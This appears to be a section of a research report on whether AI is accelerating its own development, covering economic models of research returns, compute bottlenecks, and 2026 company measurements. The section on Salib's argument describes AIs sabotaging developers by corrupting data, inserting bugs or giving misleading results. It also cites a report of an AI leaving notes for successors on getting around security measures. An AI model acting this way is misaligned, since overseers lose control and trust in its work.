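The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 give a return of 1.2, as do values of 0.36 and 0.3. But after five doublings, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 8.5 with the first pair and only to about 9.7 with the second. Even a perfect estimate of the return would therefore not determine the speed of an explosion.

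Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected measurements of how quickly software reduces the computing power needed for a given level of performance. For training language models, the requirement halved about every 8 months, though the true figure could be between 5 and 14. The cost of running them halved about every 3.6 months, but that figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on about six months for both. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster than that number.

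Two later studies made similar estimates. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled the size of the initial speed-up and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared several areas of AI and argued that the data were too poor to settle the matter. The table gives the figures Tadepalli compiled, including one by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess.

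| Study | Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

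Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not independent. Davidson and Houlden write that their estimates and those of Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on one earlier study. Most of the ranges also include values below 1. Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1, and they warn that their measures of both research effort and results are very imperfect.

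Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the most recent. He pooled four measurements and concluded that software improvements make AI about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. These rates are so close that a different choice of data can reverse the answer. If research effort tripled each year, as in some estimates that also count computing power, his estimate of the return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.84.

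Tadepalli adds a second condition because he rejects the idea that many weak researchers can replace a strong one. Cheaper AI labour helps only with tasks that AI can do, so the share of research tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough. He uses METR's time horizons to estimate this. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. The return he calculates for this condition is 3.45, above the required 1, but the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

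That comfortable margin depends on Tadepalli's assumption that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. His figures imply that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. Five doublings, which would take less than two years at the pace since 2023, would leave 1% of that work. But choosing what to study may be hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

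Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges of his inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs to measure. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

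### How strong the loops are now

The estimates of *λ*/*β* show what could happen once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration" while people still do much of the work. In such an acceleration, AI would speed up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power.

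They argue that improvement would feed on itself if the product of three numbers exceeded 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much better software raises AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that making software 10% more efficient adds about 0.6 points (an elasticity of 6.5). The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity, which would have to be at least 15% for the product to exceed 1.

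Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the third number, so they made a rough calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers had by then estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. In the series, *k* is a little under 0.6, so an initial 10% gain would grow to about 24%.

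This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up the experiments they have to wait for. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%. But they also cite another estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

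An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the value of a point. If the last four points alone had doubled productivity, each would have raised it by about 19%, which is above the threshold even with the original inputs. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to increase, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than threefold a year while software is improving no faster than that, the return to research is below 1.

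Even if the condition is met, it may not stay met. If AI speeds up only some parts of the process, the other parts come to limit the total saving, as with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, and the "growth spurt" ends. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities is more likely in the near term, especially in coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. Their calculation also leaves out the revenue that more capable AI earns, which pays for more chips and data. This could sustain an acceleration even if software feedback alone was too weak, though they expect it to work more slowly.

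The most important missing number is how much extra capability raises research productivity, which companies could measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial, in which a company might give some research teams the newer model and others the older one. The trial would need many teams and a sound measure of research output to detect a 15% difference.

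## What could stop the loop from closing

Even if one new model made a company's research 15% more productive, the next might not do the same. Research needs several inputs, and better AI supplies only some of them. Several critics accept that AI can help build better AI, but expect a shortage of something else, such as chips, sound judgement or easy discoveries, to keep the process slow or end it early.

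### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Suppose an AI company gets ten times as much research labour by running thousands of AI researchers, but has no extra computing power for experiments. Each researcher can then run only a tenth as many experiments. The extra researchers can partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, running them on smaller models and stopping failures early. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input, here labour, can replace another, here computing power.

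Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies a standard economic formula to the problem:

*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power for research and *L* is research labour, all set to 1 today. Davidson gives the two inputs equal weight, so *α* is 0.5. If *ρ* is below zero, a fixed amount of computing power limits the pace of progress, however much labour the company adds. The research institute Epoch AI had illustrated the objection with a *ρ* of −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. With that value, ten times the research labour makes progress only about 2.4 times as fast. The table shows the speed-up under this and two milder assumptions.

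| Research labour | *ρ* = −0.4 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times today's | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The results also depend on giving labour and computing power equal weights. If computing power is already the scarcer input and has a weight of 0.8, ten times the labour makes progress only 1.4 times as fast at a *ρ* of −0.4. With a weight of 0.2, it makes progress 5.2 times as fast.

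Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from how far the companies shifted towards computing in response. An elasticity above 1 means that labour can replace computing without hitting a ceiling. At that estimate, and with Davidson's equal weights, ten times as many researchers would make progress about 4.6 times as fast.

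Their second model uses the number of large experiments a company can run instead of its raw computing power. As a company's best models grow, an experiment at close to full size needs more computing power, so the same chips can run fewer of them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

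The evidence isn't enough to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

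If the elasticity is above 1, the earlier growth condition, that *λ* must exceed *β*, still applies. If it is below 1, software can improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a constant human staff could then cause an explosion too. At exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but only labour's share of *λ* counts. If labour and compute have equal weights, the earlier *λ* of 0.6 falls to 0.3, which is below the *β* of 0.5, so progress slows.

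Davidson anticipated the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second model in a note he wrote four months before they published. He argues that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If experiments were useful only near full size, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, but he says it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, because companies also hired many more researchers during that decade.

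Davidson also objects to borrowing estimates from other industries. These estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. He cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

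He concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean the ceiling matters little at first but a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he later wrote with Houlden, gives about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These estimates are judgements informed by models, and nobody has tested the formula anywhere near the range in which they use it.

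AI researchers also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat computing power for running AI researchers, for their experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A company that runs more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips has fewer left for experiments. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so a shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion even when both of his conditions are met.

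### Better chips still take years

AI can help relieve the shortage by designing better chips. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuitry for a flagship AMD graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. A model rewrote the code that describes the circuits and used design software to verify that each block behaved as before. OpenAI described this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months.

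The figure is OpenAI's own, and "up to" means it is the best result, not a typical one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used unmodified versions of its GPT models. The evidence is firmer for Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip, because the company has working samples. Its engineers estimate that changes the models proposed shrank the circuitry in two of the chip's main units by about 13% and 10%.

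If a whole chip did become 14% better and gave a company 14% more computing power, research would speed up by about 7%, assuming computing and labour count equally and *ρ* is 0. That would be valuable but would arrive late. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI began designing Jalapeño in mid-2024 and took about 16 months to go from hiring a team to sending the design for manufacturing, which is extremely fast for such a chip. Samples were running by June 2026, and OpenAI planned small deployments for late 2026 and a wider rollout in 2027. Even this fast project took more than two years to deliver its first useful chips. AMD has sent some of the new changes for manufacturing and is keeping others for future versions.

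OpenAI's Jalapeño chip isn't designed for training new models, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). But a chip that only runs finished models can still help build their successors, because it can run AI systems that do research. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the software feedback loop from the loops that run through chip technology and chip production. The hardware loops could continue after software progress stalls, but each round takes much longer.

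Companies may also run short of training data. AI has improved partly because companies trained it on exponentially more data, which they can't do forever. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data. That answers the general objection, but for some research skills the useful data may be the results of experiments, which again take time and chips.

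### More agents, less from each

*Lossy self-improvement*, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, identifies three assumptions behind RSI: models can keep improving themselves, each model yields a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but he thinks friction within the research process will undermine all three assumptions and that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

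Some of the friction comes from coordinating agents. Lambert describes a researcher who benefits greatly from running three or four at once. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. He illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *s* of the work can't be split up, *n* agents speed up the whole by

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

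Suppose one person has to choose the tasks and judge the results, and this takes up 20% of the time on a project. Ten agents sharing the rest of the work would make the project 3.6 times as fast and 100 agents would make it 4.8 times as fast, but no number of agents could make it more than five times as fast.

A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is fixed or temporary. If AI took over three quarters of the person's work, the limit would rise from five to 20. Lambert expects that AI managers would also have trouble thinking of enough useful tasks. He adds that copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth agent may have nothing new to try. Greater variety among the models would help, but a company would have to develop it.

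Complexity is a second source of friction. An agent can do well when it has a single score to raise, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of refining a trained model lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. During Lambert's doctorate, people were excited about AutoML, software that searched for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects today's agents, which can do far more than AutoML could, to change it, but he doubts that they will replace the best researchers soon.

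Finally, Lambert doubts that companies will let AI decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He considers this a minor source of friction, and a company worried about its competitors could choose to let AI decide after all.

Lambert gives good reasons to expect the ten-thousandth agent to add less than the tenth. He doesn't measure how much less, so his forecast of roughly linear progress is a judgement. Such diminishing returns would reduce *k*, the strength of the feedback, but not to zero.

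### Choosing goals and judging results

Zitong Yang described two gaps to Der Spiegel, in choosing goals and in judging results, and both leave work for people. Yang wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI at the time, according to Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*. In his view, a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out all the smaller tasks itself, which today's models can't do.

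Schlak reported that developers at Anthropic still had to check AI-written code line by line because it too often didn't work. Yang warned that self-improvement may stop after the first round if an AI can't tell whether its own work is good. He called verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems".

Even a fairly accurate check can let through many bad changes. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are improvements, and its check is right 90% of the time. It accepts 90 improvements but also 90 of the 900 changes that don't help, so half of what it adopts is useless or harmful. If the check is right 99% of the time, it accepts 99 improvements and only nine bad changes. A modest improvement in judgement can therefore help much more than generating more proposals.

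People are already handing some of the checking to AI systems. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark reported that most of the people he met at leading AI companies now coded entirely through AI systems, and increasingly had these systems write the tests and check the code too. He concluded that AI could automate a major component of AI research. But people may delegate checking because it is convenient, before anyone has shown that AI does it reliably. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR also pointed to the gap between easily checked benchmark tasks and real AI research.

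Jeff Clune, whose team built the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more hopeful than Yang. He told Schlak that solutions to all the obstacles exist and need only refinement, and he compared self-improving AI to image generation a decade ago, which was poor but improved dramatically within a few years. Even so, he gave only a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years, by mid-2028, and 50% within five. Clune knows the field well, but he also co-founded a start-up that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system.

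Some progress may not require AI to have brilliant ideas. Dean Ball distinguishes between automating the routine work of AI research and automating genius. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), he predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents.

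Such a workforce could clean data, tune settings, repair code and run experiments around the clock without inventing a new kind of model. Companies already make much of their progress through this kind of trial and error, so automating it could matter a great deal. Lambert thinks it would make the industry extremely good at refining its current methods, but doubts it would produce the new approaches that some abilities may require, such as learning continuously after release. If he is right, routine automation would speed up progress until the current methods were exhausted, and progress would then stall until someone found a better approach.

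### Discoveries get harder

Diminishing returns are central to the philosopher David Thorstad's paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion would require AI to improve at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that its proponents haven't provided enough evidence for such a strong claim. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, bottlenecks to hold back the rest of the process, and physical limits to slow hardware growth.

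One of Thorstad's examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Economists found that keeping this pace required about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. He takes this as evidence that research gets harder even in a field famous for rapid growth.

The same example can support the opposite conclusion. Over 40 years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about a million. If the researchers had been AIs running on those chips, their number might also have grown about a million-fold, far more than the 18-fold increase that the work required. Real chip research also needs factories and money, so this doesn't prove that an explosion would have happened, but it shows why the ratio *λ*/*β* matters more than diminishing returns alone.

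Thorstad also argues that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the resources people put into it. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in areas such as chess. But Ord pointed out that a linear rise in Elo ratings corresponds to exponential growth in the odds of winning.

His demand for evidence is harder to answer. Most of the estimated ranges for *λ*/*β* include values below 1, and even a value above 1 today might fall as the remaining ideas get harder to find. Physical limits will end improvement eventually, but that could happen soon after AI reaches human ability or long after.

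### Would an AI want a better successor?

Most discussions of self-improvement assume that an AI would want it, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," states If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies the book of that name. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a better successor would threaten an AI for the same reasons that a superior AI might threaten people. (He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

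Salib starts from three common premises about AI risk. A highly capable system could have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it would benefit from acquiring resources and preventing others from shutting it down. And nobody knows how to reliably give a system the goals they intend. Salib argues that if these premises apply to people who build AI, they also apply to an AI that builds its successor.

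Copying the old AI's training objective into the new one wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI can learn goals in training that differ from its objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect all of them. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless.

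Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips but came to value bending metal. It trains a better successor on the same objective, and the successor learns to value casting metal instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but it would cast metal that the first AI wants to bend, so the first AI would have done better not to build it.

An AI would hold back from improving itself only if it could recognise this danger and didn't know how to prevent it. Salib thinks AIs will probably learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to align their successors. He points out that most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". Competition might push AIs to continue anyway, as it does companies.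 But Salib thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than companies, because there might be only a few of them and they might be able to inspect each other's code.

The argument applies most directly to an AI building a successor. It also applies when an AI changes its own weights through further training, since that could change its goals. In a reply to critics, Salib wrote that an AI whose goals had already changed wouldn't want to change them back, because it would judge the matter by its new goals. He considers faster hardware less risky for the AI, and faster software that leaves its weights alone would presumably be just as low-risk. He excludes tools that have no model of their own goals, so his argument doesn't cover most AI-assisted research.

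The main weakness is that developers decide whether to train a successor. They choose the data, pay for the chips and start the training run, and they can retrain or replace a model that won't help. Salib acknowledges that people might push AI past human ability themselves. A reluctant AI would stop them only if it could resist effectively. He suggests that AIs might do so by corrupting researchers' data, inserting bugs or producing misleading results, and that this might save people from building superintelligence. But a company whose AI was secretly sabotaging its work would already have lost control of that AI, and the same sabotage could ruin alignment research.

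There is also slight evidence that some models may not see their successors as rivals. Schlak cites a Reuters report, based on several sources, that an AI inside OpenAI left notes on how future versions of it could get around security measures. If the report is accurate, that AI was helping its successors. One incident doesn't refute Salib's argument, especially as nobody has published an explanation of why the AI wrote the notes.

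### What limits the speed and what would stop the process

Chips, data and coordination mainly limit the speed of progress. Even the lowest ceiling in Davidson's note would allow research at about twice today's pace, and companies could raise the ceiling by adding chips. Slow chip production would not prevent a burst of progress in software, but it could determine how long the burst lasted. An acceleration could end if research gets harder, but progress would continue more slowly.

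Poor judgement could stop a closed loop completely. An AI that can't tell better successors from worse ones will eventually adopt changes that damage its ability to do research, and more chips would only speed this up. People can prevent this by choosing the goals and checking the results themselves. Research would then continue at whatever pace they could manage, with AI assisting or doing most of the work of building its successors, but the loop would not be closed.

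An AI's reluctance would stop recursive self-improvement only if the AI could overrule its developers. The developers could stop it at any time by not training the next model, as long as they still control the chips and their competitors also stop training new models.

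## What the companies' measurements show

Bottlenecks in chips, judgement and coordination may already be slowing research, but few people outside the AI companies have the records needed to measure by how much. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all released some figures in 2026.

Some of these figures measure inputs, such as how much code AI writes or how much a company spends on agents. Others measure how many tasks the agents complete. A few measure outputs, meaning how fast the company's models improve.

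Only the rate at which models improve is direct evidence about RSI, because the process is recursive only if better models make later models improve faster. Agents might halve the time a company's researchers need to prepare experiments, but each experiment could still wait a week for chips. The company would record more code and more completed tasks, but its next model might arrive no sooner. If models start improving faster, a bigger budget could be the cause, so the company also has to show that AI was responsible.

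### Code and money

Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged (approved and added to its shared software) in May 2026. At Google DeepMind the share is over 75%, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, not whether the company got more done. A team that handed all its coding to AI would score 100% even if its output did not change.

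The amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimated how much this had raised a researcher's total output. The increase must be less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job, but under standard economic assumptions he found a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone in all his models.

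That result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes two lines to do what a person did in one, the real increase in code is only fourfold. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost an outside customer just over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. For the heaviest tenth of users, the daily figure was at least $23,000 by October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the site iXBT, adds that agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. More than two thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once.

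Spending can rise even if the amount of work doesn't, because newer models may cost more to use. Willison noticed that spending per researcher had climbed steeply in late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

In September, OpenAI wrote that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays "of effort" for every workday of human labour. This figure measures input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a workday to it. Kahn, however, described it as more than three days of research output.

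OpenAI's count of experiments is a slightly more direct measure of research progress. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company pointed out that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. It expected overall progress to lag behind such figures, since the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

### What the agents can finish

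OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

OpenAI explained in September how it made estimates of this kind. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers had given them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The September estimates counted a task as successful even if someone had helped, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

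Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the measured success rate. If 40 tasks in 100 had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 60, their true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. An AI judge may also accept work that a researcher would later reject.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement could also come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without the agents getting better at either.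 Conversely, researchers may give their agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more, which would hide real progress.

A larger budget can also raise the success rate, because it pays for more attempts at each task. In the chart that Willison reproduced, the median researcher spent about $50 a day in April and almost 50 times that by October. The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled between March and October. Some of the extra money paid for more tasks and some for better models, so these figures can't show how much the agents would have improved on a fixed budget.

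The breakdown by type of work shows more clearly what still depends on people. Agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions, but only 35% of the time at launching training runs and 29% at building environments for training and testing models. Reinforcement learning depends on those environments, so a low success rate at building them could hold back the next model even if agents did everything else well.

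Google DeepMind's figures show a similar gap between writing code and finishing a job. Its staff delegated 7.5% of code changes entirely to an agent in April and 11.9% in September. People still worked on the other 88% or so, although AI wrote most of the code. The company's new model, Argon, solved only about half the problems in an internal test.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a project is harder to define than completing a task.

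The company has also reported a 52-fold speed-up of training code. As with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, this can save at most the time the code used to take.

### Ideas and open-ended research

RAND's researchers found no systematic reporting on how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. OpenAI's November report fills a small part of that gap. The company asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining credited all the main ideas to people.

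The answers differed for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI rated "High" for self-improvement. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

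These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea that came out of a conversation is hard to divide. One pretraining researcher thought he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all confident that this would last.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an outside experiment in July that tested agents on whole research questions. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers listed the main questions their papers answered. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, to answer the same questions. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the results in training or looked them up.

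The agents managed the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer pointed out problems that the human reviewers would later raise, the agents added caveats instead of fixing them. They also finished hours early, having used less than half of their budget for model use.

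Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also came before GPT-6 Astra and the later models in OpenAI's figures. Still, the agents failed at deciding what to pursue and at recognising when a result is too weak to rely on, both of which people at OpenAI still do.

### Are models improving faster?

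The table compares the three companies' recent progress with an earlier or outside estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic use their own versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score described earlier.

| Models | Comparison rate | Recent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, as tracked by OpenAI | 14 points a year since late 2024, estimated by Epoch AI | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | 1.2 |
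| Google DeepMind's Gemini | 0.091 points a month | 0.118 points a month since April 2026 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Rate before October 2025 | Rate since October 2025 | 1.9 |

OpenAI's ratio is the least informative. Its two estimates come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods, so the ratio isn't a proper before-and-after comparison.

Google DeepMind's index, which combines 92 tests, shows a 30% acceleration. If real, that would mean the company makes nearly 16 months of progress in a year. But the difference is not statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation in the scores could have produced it. This doesn't rule out an acceleration, since a few months of data may be too little to detect one.

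This result fits Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The report also found that AI is automating some parts of the work. Brin and Jain were talking about those parts, so their remarks don't contradict it. But the assessment drew partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff, and people can underestimate a gradual change as well as exaggerate it.

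An acceleration alone isn't evidence of RSI. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Coding agents weren't yet doing much of anyone's research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A new training method devised by people can evidently almost double the pace of progress.

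Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was sceptical in a September post called "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", where he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. The success rates OpenAI published in November suggest improvement, though they may cover different tasks. His question about an explosion is harder to answer from task data, because agents could complete twice as many tasks without making models improve any faster.

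Public models alone also left it unclear whether AI progress was accelerating. In the spring, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might mark the start of an acceleration. But Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large amount of training compute might explain it.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR's researchers access from 12 August to 29 October to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. In a report published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio of 1.9 in the table comes from that report, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range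 as 1.3 to 3 times.

This is the strongest public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That makes Todd's alternative explanation unlikely for the period as a whole. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that figure.

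Anthropic had reported in September that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. METR's central estimate is only just compatible with this. If progress became twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made it about 1.8 times as fast. At the top of METR's range, the same share would make it 2.6 times as fast, well above a doubling. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, published by KSL.

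Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic had been rising for weeks. The company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 times, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the later rise to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data. He adds that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The three figures therefore don't establish that the acceleration was itself accelerating.

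METR's result doesn't show whether the feedback sustains itself, because one year at the faster pace could be a one-time jump or the start of a continuing acceleration. METR found that AI's contribution was growing, but the earlier calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

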